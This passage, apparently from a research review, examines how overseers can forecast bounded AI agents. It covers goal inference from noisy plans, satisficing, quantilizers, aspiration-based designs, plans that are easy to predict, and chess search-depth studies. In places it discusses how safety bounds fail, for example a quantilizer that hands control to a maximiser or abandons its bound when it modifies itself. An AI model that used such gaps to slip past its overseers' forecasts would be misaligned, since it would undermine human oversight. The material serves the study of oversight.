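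The agent uses its budget to run a noisy version of A*, a standard route-finding method. A* scores each state by adding the distance travelled to reach it to an estimate of the distance left to the goal, and always examines the state with the lowest score next. The noisy version picks the next state at random, with exponentially higher probability for lower scores. If two states score 6 and 7, the agent is about 22,000 times as likely to pick the first when the noise setting is 0.1, but only about 7 times as likely when it is 0.5. When the budget runs out, the agent heads for the last state it picked, and plans again once it gets there or something unexpected happens.

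This uses a Boltzmann formula to add noise to the agent's planning search instead of its actions. An agent can then walk a long way in the wrong direction because it made one bad plan and followed it faithfully. If the noise were in the actions, the same walk would require a separate mistake at every step, which is very unlikely.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues infer an agent's goal from its actions using a method they call Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It is a form of particle filtering, which keeps track of many hypotheses and shifts weight between them as evidence arrives. The observer starts with, say, ten hypothetical agents for each possible goal and gives each a randomly generated partial plan. After every real action, she increases the weight of the hypothetical agents whose plans fit it and reduces the weight of the others. If a few agents end up with nearly all the weight, she replaces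 the rest with copies of them. She extends a plan only when the real agent has acted for longer than the plan covers, so she never has to work out complete plans for all the goals.

The researchers compared this with a method that computes how a Boltzmann agent would behave for each goal, and then asks which goal best explains the actions. They ran that baseline in two forms, one of which had an unfair advantage because it knew in advance which states the agent would visit. The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first when the agent was three quarters of the way through, followed by the average computing time per step:

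| Task | Possible goals | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Boltzmann baseline | Baseline with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Collecting gems behind locked doors | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

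On the gems and the servers, the ordinary baseline did no better than guessing, mainly because its calculations never finished. The new method's clearest advantage is therefore that it needs less computation. With advance knowledge, the Boltzmann baseline was more accurate on all four tasks by this stage, although the new method was ahead on three of them when the agent was only a quarter of the way through. An overseer who wants to intervene would care more about the early result.

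Some of the simulated agents planned the way the method assumes, but it also worked on others. When five people played the games, it identified their goals 79 per cent of the time in the gem game and 73 per cent in the block game. Its lowest accuracy in the block game was 43 per cent, for agents that used a cruder estimate of the distance to the goal than the method assumed. In the gem game, accuracy fell to 53 per cent for agents that gave up much sooner than assumed.

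Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested how accurately their method inferred an agent's goals, not how accurately it forecast the agent's next action. An overseer could use the same calculation to forecast actions by adding up, for each action, the weights of the hypothetical agents that plan it. She would need a great many hypothetical agents to forecast rare actions, just as she would need a great many copies if she ran copies of the agent instead.

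### Telling bad plans from slips

The method matters most when the agent is about to fail. In one of the gem puzzles, the agent needs two more keys to reach the red gem but uses the key it has on the first door and locks itself out. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed people this sequence and asked at several points which gem the agent wanted. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the door, even though they could see that it would never get there. The Boltzmann model shifted its estimate towards the yellow gem, which the agent could still reach without a key. An overseer using that model would have got the goal wrong and expected the agent to end up with the yellow gem.

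Alanqary and colleagues extended the earlier model to cover three sources of error. The agent can plan badly, slip while carrying out a good plan, or briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" for "pear". In two experiments, the model's judgements about goals correlated with people's at 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the blocks.

The Boltzmann model still did slightly better on gem puzzles where the agent only made slips. It also did well on many block puzzles with planning mistakes, probably because the agent corrected them after an action or two, so they looked like slips. An overseer may not need a detailed model of planning to foresee small errors that an agent soon reverses, but she needs one for long detours and irreversible failures, which she has most reason to worry about.

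These correlations show that the model's judgments about limited agents resemble people's, but they don't show that either forecasts those agents correctly. People are better at allowing for mistakes than at diagnosing them. When Alanqary and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had made a mistake, 81 per cent noticed one in the gem game and 70 per cent in the block game, but participants correctly identified slips only 20 per cent of the time. Someone who takes a slip for a bad plan will expect the agent to repeat it in the same place.

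### People spend limited effort in a pattern

Both methods treat the size of the budget as random. The overseer could forecast better if she knew how the agent decides when to think harder and what to think about. Resource rationality is the idea that agents make these decisions sensibly, so they keep planning only while the expected improvement in their decision is worth the effort.

Psychologists have tested this idea by making people's planning visible. Participants guided a cartoon spider through a web, with a gain or loss hidden at each stop. They could click on a stop to reveal its value, but then had to wait three seconds as a penalty. The researchers calculated the best possible clicking strategy for each level of penalty and compared it with what people did.

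In the first experiment, 95 people clicked on a stop along the most promising known route 81.5 per cent of the time, compared with 51.7 per cent for random clicking. On average, they earned less than one point per round below the highest expected score for the same number of clicks. The researchers then changed where the large gains and losses could be. People compared all the first stops when these came at the start, but followed one route to its end before trying another when they came at the end. A forecaster could have anticipated much of this from the layout alone, without measuring anyone's planning depth.

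People didn't follow the ideal strategy exactly. They tended to inspect stops in the order they would visit them, even when another order would have been just as good. Still, the ideal strategy predicted their clicks better than any of the simpler rules in seven of the eight versions of the task. But the clicking may have changed how they planned, and the webs were small enough for them to see the whole layout.

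How far an agent of this kind plans ahead varies in a predictable way. An overseer who measures the agent's planning depth in one task and assumes the same depth in another may be wrong, because an agent that uses its effort well plans further in some tasks than in others. She would have to measure how depth changes with the stakes and the effort planning requires. The chess budgets, for example, rose with the time allowed.

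### The same behaviour can fit many limits

The most serious objection to this view is that one can never separate an agent's limits from its goals by observing its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent everything that turns a goal into behaviour, including biases and limits, as a planner. A planner *p* takes a reward function R and produces a policy π, so that *p*(R) = π. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one can always choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward.

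Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation that fits does not rule out such planners either, however contrived they seem, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. It is very simple to describe an agent that wants nothing and just follows its habits, one that wants to do exactly what it does at each moment, or one that wants the opposite and always picks its worst option. A realistic account of a person is longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Any reasonable explanation also has a counterpart, with the goal and the planner both reversed, that fits equally well and is about as simple.

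But they assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy. She can predict every action perfectly but can't determine what the agent wants. That is a serious problem for someone building a machine to serve human preferences. An overseer who only wants to forecast an agent under familiar conditions doesn't need to know which explanation is true, because they all lead to the same forecast.

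Two explanations of an agent's behavior can fit the same tests but lead to different forecasts when its search depth changes. Suppose an overseer tests an agent in a corridor with a reward of 3 one step to the left and a reward of 10 to the right, which she moves further away in each run. The agent goes right when the 10 is three steps away and left when it is four steps away. She might conclude that it has a planning depth of three. But an agent that searches the whole corridor with a discount factor of 0.6 would do the same, because it values the 3 at 1.80 and the 10 at 2.16 from three steps away and 1.30 from four. If the developer doubles the search depth, the first agent will go right when the 10 is four steps away, while the second will still go left.

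The overseer can separate these two explanations by raising the distant reward to 100. The discounting agent would value it at about 13 from four steps away and go right, but the agent that looks three steps ahead would still not find it. She could also change the budget herself, which is usually much easier with software than with people. Neither test would prove what the agent wants, since some planner will fit any combination of results, but her forecasts would become more reliable within the range of budgets she had tried. Beyond that range, several explanations would fit the whole record and give different forecasts for the new case, which is the problem that *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* describes for beliefs.

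Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions that no amount of observation can supply, and they think people make such assumptions whenever they judge each other's motives. Jacob and colleagues made one when they assumed that every chess player wants to win. An overseer who helped write an agent's goal has better grounds than most observers for an assumption about what the agent wants, but Levine's account of the Hugging Face attack shows that the assumption can still be wrong.

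### Measuring AI agents

Language models that write out their reasoning seem easier to forecast, because an overseer could read their search instead of inferring it. Chen and colleagues found that the models they studied looked ahead between 1.00 and 3.48 moves on average in four-in-a-row, counting both players' moves, while earlier research put human players at four to six. Every forecasting rule that used the search trees in the models' text predicted moves better than a rule that ignored the text and scored all legal moves alike.

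The depth measured from the text was still the wrong number to use in a forecast, because using positions deeper than the first move made predictions worse in the comparison of forecasting rules. An overseer who relied on that depth would overestimate how far ahead the model looks when choosing a move. By contrast, earlier work on human players of the same game found that a rule using deep search predicted moves better. A method calibrated on people may therefore mislead overseers of language models.

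Chen and colleagues could study only 14 of the 27 models in their tournament, because the companies behind the others release only summaries of their models' reasoning. The forecasts also could be made only after the model had finished its search, so an overseer would need to delay the model's move while she analysed the search.

Limits on how many actions an agent may take are easier to observe than limits on its search. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, raised the action limit from 20 to 40 on the same tasks. With 20 actions, Claude Opus 5 ran out in only 0.5 per cent of rounds, and doubling the limit raised its success rate by 1.8 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash ran out in 89.2 per cent of rounds with 20 actions, and doubling the limit raised its success rate from 3 to 13 per cent. It spent many of the extra actions rereading files and repeating commands,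 and still ran out in 44.1 per cent of rounds. An overseer who knew the limit but not how each agent used its actions couldn't have forecast the effect of doubling it.

An overseer's forecasts would be more useful if she could calculate what an agent can do with a given amount of computation. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call for models that predict which decisions are too hard for a system and which are easy enough. They compare this with judging a law student who fails an exam. If the student reads slowly and has a poor memory, we blame a lack of ability, but if she is known to be brilliant, we suspect a lack of effort. An overseer who sees an agent miss a harmful opportunity has to make the same kind of judgement before giving it more computing power.

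Critch and Krueger also explain why nobody has a satisfactory general theory of this. Standard probability theory requires a reasoner to give the same probability to any two logically equivalent statements, but discovering the equivalence can take a lot of computation, so a limited reasoner will often break this rule. One proposal, logical induction, describes a reasoner whose beliefs come to obey the rules of probability over time. Critch and Krueger point out that this proposal sets no upper limit on what a reasoner can achieve and gives no practical estimate of how much computation a particular task would take.

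## The view that agents should settle for good-enough plans people can follow

A limited agent is hard to foresee partly because it tries to do as well as it can within its limits. If searching a little deeper turns up a slightly better plan, the agent switches to it, however odd the new plan looks to overseers. Some researchers would instead ask the agent only for a plan that meets a certain standard. Several plans usually do, and the designer can decide how the agent picks one. The idea began as a theory of how people and animals manage with little computation. Later versions use the choice among acceptable plans to keep an agent close to familiar behaviour, or to make its plans easier to follow.

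### The first option that passes

Simon described satisficing in two papers, published in 1955 and 1956. In the first, he replaced a full ranking of outcomes with a division into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. Someone selling a house might decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. The threshold rises if satisfactory options are easy to find and falls if they are hard to find. In the second paper, he imagined an animal that can see only a few moves ahead and wanders until it spots food. He concluded that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, "optimize".

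To forecast what a satisficing agent will do, an overseer has to know its threshold, the order in which it examines its options, and what it does when nothing passes. In an analysis of 628 used-car dealers, 97 per cent relied on some form of satisficing. Most of them started near the middle of the price range for comparable cars and cut the price by about 3 per cent if a car hadn't sold after 24 days. Anyone who knows this rule and when a car arrived can forecast a price cut weeks ahead without working out which price would earn the dealer most. The arrival date matters because two almost identical cars can have different prices if one has been there longer and has already had a price cut.

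In the corridor, an agent that looks three steps ahead finds both rewards. If it wants the best one, it goes right. If it satisfices, its first step depends on the details of its search:

| Threshold | Order of search | Rewards that pass | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | nearest squares first | 3 and 10 | left |
| 3 | everything on the right first | 3 and 10 | right |
| 5 | any | 10 | right |
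| 12, lowered by 4 if nothing passes | any | 10 | right |
| 12, lowered by 10 if nothing passes | nearest squares first | 3 and 10 | left |

An overseer who knows the threshold is 3, but thinks both search orders equally likely, can only give each direction a probability of one half. She could have forecast the maximising agent's direction with certainty, so in this case the lower standard makes her forecast worse.

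Settling for a good-enough plan can make an agent's choice harder to foresee in any problem, because the best option also passes every threshold the agent can reach. Lowering the threshold may add to the options an overseer must consider, but it never removes any. For example, a delivery robot can visit five addresses in 120 different orders. If 30 of those orders come within 10 per cent of the shortest distance and the robot accepts any of them, an overseer who doesn't know its search order has about a 3 per cent chance of naming the one it will use. She can predict the outcome much more safely, since the robot will reach all five addresses and travel at most 10 per cent further than necessary.

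Satisficing helps the overseer more if she knows the search order. An agent that searches the nearest squares first with a threshold of 3 goes left whether its planning depth is 2, 3 or 30, because it stops searching once it finds the reward of 3. She doesn't need to know the depth, as she did when the agent was looking for the best reward.

### Sampling from the top of a known distribution

A threshold sets a minimum but no maximum, so a satisficing agent may still choose an extreme plan. It might build a second agent that maximises, since that could be a very effective way to reach the threshold. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the AI safety institute where Jessica Taylor worked, describes this problem and summarises her alternative, the quantilizer. Taylor presented the quantilizer at a workshop in 2016.

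The designer of a quantilizer first chooses a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The agent sorts the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction *q* of the base distribution, and draws one of those at random. According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, the agent is a maximiser when *q* is 0 and returns something from the best 10 per cent when *q* is 0.1. If several actions tie at the cut-off, the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to the base distribution.

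This procedure limits how often the agent can do something unusual. Let C be any class of actions, such as trades that would crash the stock market, and let γ(C) be its probability under the base distribution. The actions that the agent keeps have a total probability of *q*, so it has to multiply each of their probabilities by 1/*q* to make them add up to 1. It never takes the others. The probability that it does something in C is therefore

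Q(C) = γ(C and kept) / *q* ≤ γ(C) / *q*

A quantilizer can make no class of actions more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base distribution. With *q* = 0.01, an action that the base distribution produces once in a million choices happens at most once in ten thousand. As MIRI reports, Taylor showed that the same limit applies to expected cost, which is at most 10 times that of following the base distribution when *q* = 0.1, and at most 100 times when *q* = 0.01.

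An overseer can use this bound without knowing the agent's utility function or how it searches. The bound covers harmful actions she has never thought of, provided they are rare in the base distribution. But it helps her very little in predicting which action the agent will take. Suppose there are a million actions, all equally likely in the base distribution and no two with the same utility. With *q* = 0.01, the agent picks at random from the best 10,000, so even an overseer who could rank them all would guess correctly only once in ten thousand attempts on average. If the designer reduced *q* to one in a million, that overseer could predict the action every time, but the bound would then allow a one-in-a-million action to become certain.

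### Finding a distribution to trust

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with a single rotten one. The pick is very likely to be safe, whereas an agent searching for an extreme apple might end up choosing only among bad ones. The comparison depends on somebody knowing that the heap is mostly sound. *Embedded Agency* asks where such trusted distributions would come from, and how a designer should estimate the expected cost or choose an acceptable level of risk. It cautions that accepting more risk will seem to improve the agent's performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

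Nobody knows how to write down a suitable distribution for general use. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers training a model on the actions people take and sampling from it. In a simpler version, the agent ranks recorded demonstrations by score and imitates only those near the top. The research leader's software secretary could learn this way from her old replies. It would inherit whatever she did badly, and it would have nothing to imitate when a letter was unlike any she had answered.

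Checking that harmful actions are rare also takes a lot of evidence. If an overseer samples 10,000 actions from the base distribution and finds no harmful ones, she can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. For a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01, that bound would guarantee only that less than 3 per cent of its choices are harmful. To show with the same confidence that the base rate is below one in a million, she would need about three million samples with no harmful actions.

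A base distribution based on human behaviour also limits what the agent can achieve. If people almost never take actions that would cure a disease, a cautious quantilizer will almost never take them either. Reducing *q* makes such actions more likely, but also makes rare, harmful actions more likely. According to MIRI, Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly when the ordinary actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

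MIRI suggests that a quantilizer could avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser, because doing so may be very unlikely under the base distribution. That seems plausible for a secretary answering letters, but less so for a programming agent, which runs optimisers as an ordinary part of its job. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its method of choosing when it improves itself or builds other agents, so an overseer might be unable to rely on the bound once the agent did either.

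### Many choices in a row

The bound applies to one draw, but agents that plan make long series of choices, so small risks add up even in the best case. If the secretary has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance of doing something very strange with each letter, its chance of doing so at least once in a thousand letters could be nearly 10 per cent. At 40 letters an hour, it would get through a thousand in 25 hours.

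Whole plans are a bigger problem. Suppose an agent chooses ten times, each time from ten actions that are equally common in the base distribution, and that *q* is 0.1, so it always takes the best action. The base distribution would produce that sequence about once in ten billion runs, but the agent produces it in every run. Each action is fairly ordinary, yet together they may form a plan that no person would ever have carried out. Taylor herself showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

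A designer could avoid this by quantilizing once over complete policies, so the factor of 1/*q* applies only once. However, an agent with three actions in each of 20 states has about 3.5 billion possible policies, and SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* notes that methods that must examine a large share of the possible policies soon become impractical. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* offers a faster method that runs in polynomial time, but it assumes that the harm from each choice is independent of the other choices. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.) Under this method, the agent can choose based on the present state alone, so an overseer would not need to track its history. But the assumption excludes the harm that worried her, where several harmless-looking actions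 do damage only in combination.

### Goals stated as acceptable ranges

A quantilizer still ranks actions by a single utility function. SatisfIA, a research project co-founded by the mathematician Jobst Heitzig, drops the utility function too. Its agents instead receive an aspiration, a set of acceptable results. For example, SatisfIA would give an AI system that manages the climate the goal of keeping warming between zero and two degrees without reducing the world's GDP, rather than a function of temperature and GDP to maximise.

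*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) turns this into an algorithm for tasks with several measures of success. One example task is to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent first works backwards from the end of the task to find which average results it can reach from each state. At each step it selects a few candidate actions and gives each one an aspiration that would be reachable afterwards. It then sets the candidates' probabilities so that their average result falls within its current aspiration, draws one at random, and carries a new aspiration forward to the next state.

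If the corridor is treated as a single choice between its two rewards, 3 and 10, an agent that aims for an average reward of exactly 5 must choose at random, going right with a probability of 2/7, since 10 × 2/7 + 3 × 5/7 = 5. Over many runs, the overseer can forecast the average exactly. In any one run, the agent gets either 3 or 10, and her best possible probability score for its first step is 0.60, not much better than the 0.69 for a fifty-fifty forecast. If the designer accepted any average between 5 and 10, the agent could go right every time, and she could forecast that with certainty. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* proves that the simplest kind of agent, with one measure and an exact target, hits the target on average whenever the target is feasible.

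For a longer task, she would also need to know the agent's current aspiration. SatisfIA describes agents that adjust their aspirations after good or bad luck, so an agent may do different things in the same place depending on what happened earlier. The guarantees also assume that the agent has an accurate model of the world. Dima and colleagues consider only worlds with finitely many states, where the agent can observe everything relevant and can never return to a state it has left. Even the corridor violates the last condition, because an agent can step right and then back.

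In SatisfIA's designs, the main benefit of an aspiration is that several actions may meet it, so the agent can choose among them using safety criteria, such as how much an action would change the agent's surroundings or how unusual it is. These criteria matter because an agent that picked an acceptable plan at random might well pick a harmful one, if harmful ways of reaching the goal are common. Some of the criteria could also help an overseer foresee what the agent will do, since an agent that avoids novelty should repeat itself more. But SatisfIA's criteria also include the level of randomisation, and a designer who increased it for safety would make the next action harder to forecast.

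The SatisfIA project has a working hypothesis that its agents will be "in some essential respects predictable and controlled". When it published this in 2024, the project said its work was exploratory and had no clear conclusions. Its approach also requires designers to program the decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from the agent's knowledge, so the agent can't be one large trained network.

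### Plans that reveal how they will continue

A designer could also spend the freedom directly on making the agent easy to predict. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, consider a robot that works beside a person who already knows its goal. The robot may have to clear several objects from a table, for example, and the person wants to know in which order. They call a plan *t*-predictable to the extent that someone who has seen its first *t* actions can work out all the rest:

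P*ₜ*(plan) = P(remaining actions | start, goal, first *t* actions)

The robot treats every plan that achieves the goal as good enough. Among these, it chooses solely by foreseeability, picking the plan for which a person could best predict the rest.

To calculate this probability, the robot needs a model of the person. Fisac and colleagues assume that she expects it to be roughly efficient, and they represent her expectations with a Boltzmann model based on the cost *c* of each way of finishing:

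P*ₜ*(plan) = exp(−β *c*(this remainder)) / Σ exp(−β *c*(any possible remainder))

The sum covers every way the robot could finish from where it is now. Even a long remainder scores well if all the alternatives are clearly worse.

The shortest route can be hard to follow. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to visit five numbered targets. The shortest route goes to target 5 first. Target 4 is then an obvious next stop, but after that the robot could visit targets 1, 2 and 3 in several orders of similar length. If it starts with target 1 instead, people can be fairly sure that it will continue with 2, 3, 4 and 5.

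Some invented distances show how large the effect can be. With β = 1, the two routes below differ greatly in how well a person could forecast them after the first stop:

| Route | Distance to first stop | Chosen way to finish | Other ways to finish | Total distance | Chance of forecasting the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2 | 10 | 10.2 and 10.5 | 12 | 41% |
| Clearer | 3 | 11 | 14 and 15 | 14 | 94% |

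On the second route, the robot travels 17 per cent further than on the shortest, and the person is more than twice as likely to foresee the rest of its route. A designer who accepted routes up to 20 per cent longer than the shortest could choose this one, but a 10 per cent limit would rule it out.

Fisac and colleagues apply the same idea to movement. If a robot can go through either of two passages, it should take the narrower one, because a wide passage allows many paths that are about equally good.

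The second formula leaves out the cost of the first *t* actions, so a robot that follows it exactly will take any detour at the start, however long, if that makes the rest of the plan even slightly clearer. When *t* = 0, the person has to forecast the whole plan before seeing any of it, and under this model the shortest route is then the most predictable.

### Telling someone the goal or the remainder

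Earlier work on robots mostly aimed at making their goals legible. Fisac and colleagues compare this with *t*-predictability, using the example of a household robot that picks up a knife. Legible behaviour lets you infer that its goal is to slice vegetables. If you already know the goal, *t*-predictable behaviour lets you foresee the order in which the robot will cut them.

A legible robot starts with a fixed goal and looks for first actions that distinguish that goal from a short list of others. A *t*-predictable robot can choose the end of its plan as well as the beginning, so it can pick an ending that is easy to convey. But it has to distinguish that ending from every other way of finishing, and there may be a great many. Legibility would help more than *t*-predictability when the overseer doesn't know the agent's goal, as in the Hugging Face attack, because the formula for *t*-predictability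 is based on an overseer who knows it.

### Two experiments with people and robots

Fisac and colleagues tested their planner online with three simulated robots. One took the shortest route, one maximised predictability after the first target, and one did so after the second. The researchers recruited 242 people and excluded 42 who failed attention checks. Each of the remaining 200 watched the robots visit no targets, one target or two, then clicked on the rest in the order they expected. A correct sequence earned a two-cent bonus.

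The model's estimates of how often people would succeed had a correlation of 0.87 with their actual success. People made the fewest errors when the number of targets they had seen matched the number the robot had planned for. Before seeing any targets, they predicted the shortest-route robot best. After seeing one, they best predicted the robot designed for one. After seeing two, they made the fewest errors with the robot designed for two, but its advantage over the robot designed for one was not statistically significant. Watching the shortest-route robot visit a second target did not significantly change how well people predicted it.

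The researchers had picked layouts where their model predicted a large gain, so the benefit would probably be smaller in a typical case. Participants had also just practised finding the quickest route themselves, which may have encouraged them to expect robots to be efficient, which the model assumes people do.

People's preferences only partly matched their prediction errors. During the experiment, those who saw no targets in advance preferred the shortest-route robot, and those who saw one preferred the robot designed to be predictable after one. Those who saw two preferred both predictable robots to the shortest-route one, but they liked the robot designed for two no more than the robot designed for one, and its strange first moves confused and frustrated some of them. Participants who had to predict that robot before it had visited two targets were harsher, and one wrote that it "almost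 seemed like it was trying to trip me up on purpose". Early actions that later make a plan clear can look irrational at the time, and an overseer deciding whether to interrupt the robot sees those actions first.

In the second experiment, 14 people from the University of California, Berkeley worked with a real robot that visited five stations. Each participant steered a small toy robot by phone to jam the sensors at the third, fourth and fifth stations before the large robot reached them, which required anticipating the order of its visits. Participants completed the task more often, and predicted the order better, when the robot chose a route meant to be predictable after the first stop than when it took the shortest route. Twelve of the 14 preferred the predictable version.

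They also rated it higher, by an average of 0.87 points on a seven-point scale. The ratings of predictability are less reliable than the others, because people's answers to those questions agreed poorly with one another (Fisac and colleagues report a consistency of 0.54, where 1 is perfect). The sample was also very small. The performance results are more convincing than the ratings, since participants who misjudged the order would arrive at the wrong station.

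### What the robot has to know about the person

The formula works only as well as its model of the person. Fisac and colleagues set β to 1 in advance and expect the right value to be lower for harder tasks, where people are less able to tell good plans from mediocre ones. If β were 0.1 in the table of invented routes, the chance of forecasting the rest of the route would be 34 per cent for the shortest one and 41 per cent for the clearer one, so the robot would travel the extra distance for very little benefit. Fisac and colleagues suggest estimating β from data on the people concerned, but an overseer's β might change as she gets tired or learns the task.

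The model also assumes that the person considers every way of finishing. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, found evidence that people don't do this. In one of their examples, a robot collects three parts to make a key and then opens either an orange door or a green one. Its path so far looks like a sensible way to collect the parts for the orange key. But a shorter way exists, so an observer who had checked every plan would conclude that the robot wants the green door. Nakahashi and Yamada expect many people to miss the shorter way and say orange.

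Nakahashi and Yamada explain this as a bias towards predictable plans, in which people consider a few plans that come easily to mind and ignore the rest. To test it, they showed 47 adults in Japan part of an agent's path in nine tasks and asked what it was trying to build. A model with the bias correlated with people's answers at 0.916, compared with 0.765 for a model that includes every plan. The second model also matched people less well in tasks where the agent had more parts left to collect, but the first did not. They had chosen tasks where the two models gave different answers, so the difference may be smaller in other tasks.

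The study asked people to infer the agent's goal, not its next action, but the result matters for forecasts too. If an overseer considers only the obvious plans, an agent that uses a clever shortcut may mislead her about its goal as well as its route, and she will then wrongly forecast everything after the shortcut. An agent that sticks to obvious plans is less likely to do this. In Nakahashi and Yamada's data, though, many people had a strong bias and some had little or none, and allowing for these differences made the model fit better. A plan that one overseer finds obvious may therefore surprise another, and the designer of an agent with several overseers would have to decide whose expectations it should meet.

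### Being understood takes computation

Satisficing saves work because the agent stops at the first plan that is good enough. But a *t*-predictable robot has to find several plans that achieve its goal and estimate, for each one, what else a person might expect after seeing its first *t* actions. With five targets left, there are 120 possible orders for visiting them, and with ten there are more than 3.6 million.

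Fisac and colleagues reduce this work by comparing each remainder with only the most efficient alternatives, since less efficient ones add very little to the sum. They tested the shortcut on 270 random layouts, counting only the two most efficient ways to finish. It chose the same plan as the full calculation in 242 layouts when the person would see one target first, and in 263 when she would see two. Where the choices differed, the shortcut's plan was on average 99 per cent as predictable as the best one. They expect the number of remaining steps to stay small in practice because people can't reason about long sequences.

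A robot with limited time to search may not find a plan that people can easily follow. If it can examine only one or two routes before it has to move, it will take whichever works, and the person beside it will have to guess what it will do next. A designer who wants an agent to be easy to follow may therefore need to give it more computation than the task alone requires.

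## Does less search make an agent easier for people to foresee?

People disagree about whether halving an agent's search depth would make it easier to foresee. Those who think rationality makes an agent foreseeable expect its overseer's forecasts to get worse. Those who compare the agent's computing power with the overseer's expect better forecasts, but only once the search is small enough for the overseer to follow. Supporters of short horizons expect better forecasts whenever the agent looks less far ahead. Those who want to measure an agent's limits expect the cut to help mainly an overseer who knows about it. Those who want agents to choose plans that people can follow think the way an agent chooses matters more than how deeply it searches.

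Chess is a good place to test these predictions because researchers can set a program's search depth exactly without changing the rest of the program. They can also compare its moves with those in enormous records of human games.

### Fifteen versions of Stockfish

Chess websites let people play against weakened programs, which are usually weakened by limiting their search depth. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) asked whether this also makes the programs play more like people. They tested Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches ahead with a fast form of minimax and uses rules written by human experts to evaluate the positions where its search stops. They ran it at each depth from 1 to 15 half-moves and compared its choices with moves people played on the website Lichess.

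Lichess gives each player a rating, which rises with skill and averages about 1500. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg drew 10,000 games from each of nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900. They left out the opening moves and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left, which gave them about 500,000 positions per band. A version scored a match if it chose the same move as the human player. Every version matched stronger players better than weaker ones, so its best result came from the 1900 band:

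| Search depth | Human moves matched, 1900 band |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39.1% |
| 5 | 35.4% |
| 9 | 39.8% |
| 11 | 40.6% |
| 15 | 41.1% |

A weakened Stockfish doesn't play like a weak human player. The version that best predicts a beginner's moves is one of the strongest. The versions that search to depths of 11, 13 and 15 matched people's moves almost equally often, although they differ considerably in strength.

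McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg ran the same test on eight versions of Leela from different stages of its training. Leela is an open-source version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and it combines a neural network with a tree search like MuZero's. Among the versions for which they reported a best result, the weakest matched 26.3 per cent of moves and the strongest 46.0 per cent. The weak versions had less training, not less search, so these figures don't show the effect of search depth.

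They then trained Maia, the same kind of network, on human games instead, with a separate version for each rating band. Maia predicts a person's next move without any tree search, although a trained network may look ahead internally. At their best, the versions they compared correctly predicted between 50.8 and 52.9 per cent of moves. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a ten-simulation tree search, Maia's accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and more simulations made no difference beyond that.

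Removing search made Maia play more like a person, but Maia had already learned from human games which moves people find natural. Tree search probably shifts such a program from those moves towards winning ones. Stockfish has no record of human moves to rely on when its search gets shallower.

### Reading the result in reverse

An overseer has the opposite task, predicting what Stockfish will play in a given position. If she predicts the move she would play herself, she is right whenever the two moves match, so the percentages in the table are also her accuracy. This is an inference, since nobody in the study predicted Stockfish's moves.

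On this reading, an overseer with a rating of about 1900 would be right 41.1 per cent of the time when the agent searches to a depth of 15, 35.4 per cent at a depth of 5, and 39.1 per cent at a depth of 1. Less search therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent easier to foresee. The result gives a little support to the idea that limits make an agent harder to foresee, but her accuracy is only two percentage points higher at the greatest depth than at the shallowest, and it doesn't rise steadily with depth.

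An overseer might use a better forecaster than her own judgement. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also measured how often the programs chose the same move as one another, which shows how well each would do if it expected Stockfish to share its choice:

| Forecaster | Depth 1 | Depth 5 | Depth 9 | Depth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 43% | 38% | 41% | 42% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 46% | 40% | 45% | 46% |
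| Strongest Leela | 47% | 41% | 46% | 47% |
| Stockfish with a depth of 9 | 46% | 52% | 100% | 63% |

The first three forecasters predict the shallowest and deepest versions of Stockfish about equally well, and do worst at a depth of 5. Even the strongest Leela, which plays far better than any person, predicts Stockfish no better at depth 1 than at depth 15. Leela evaluates positions differently from Stockfish, and a shallower search doesn't remove that difference.

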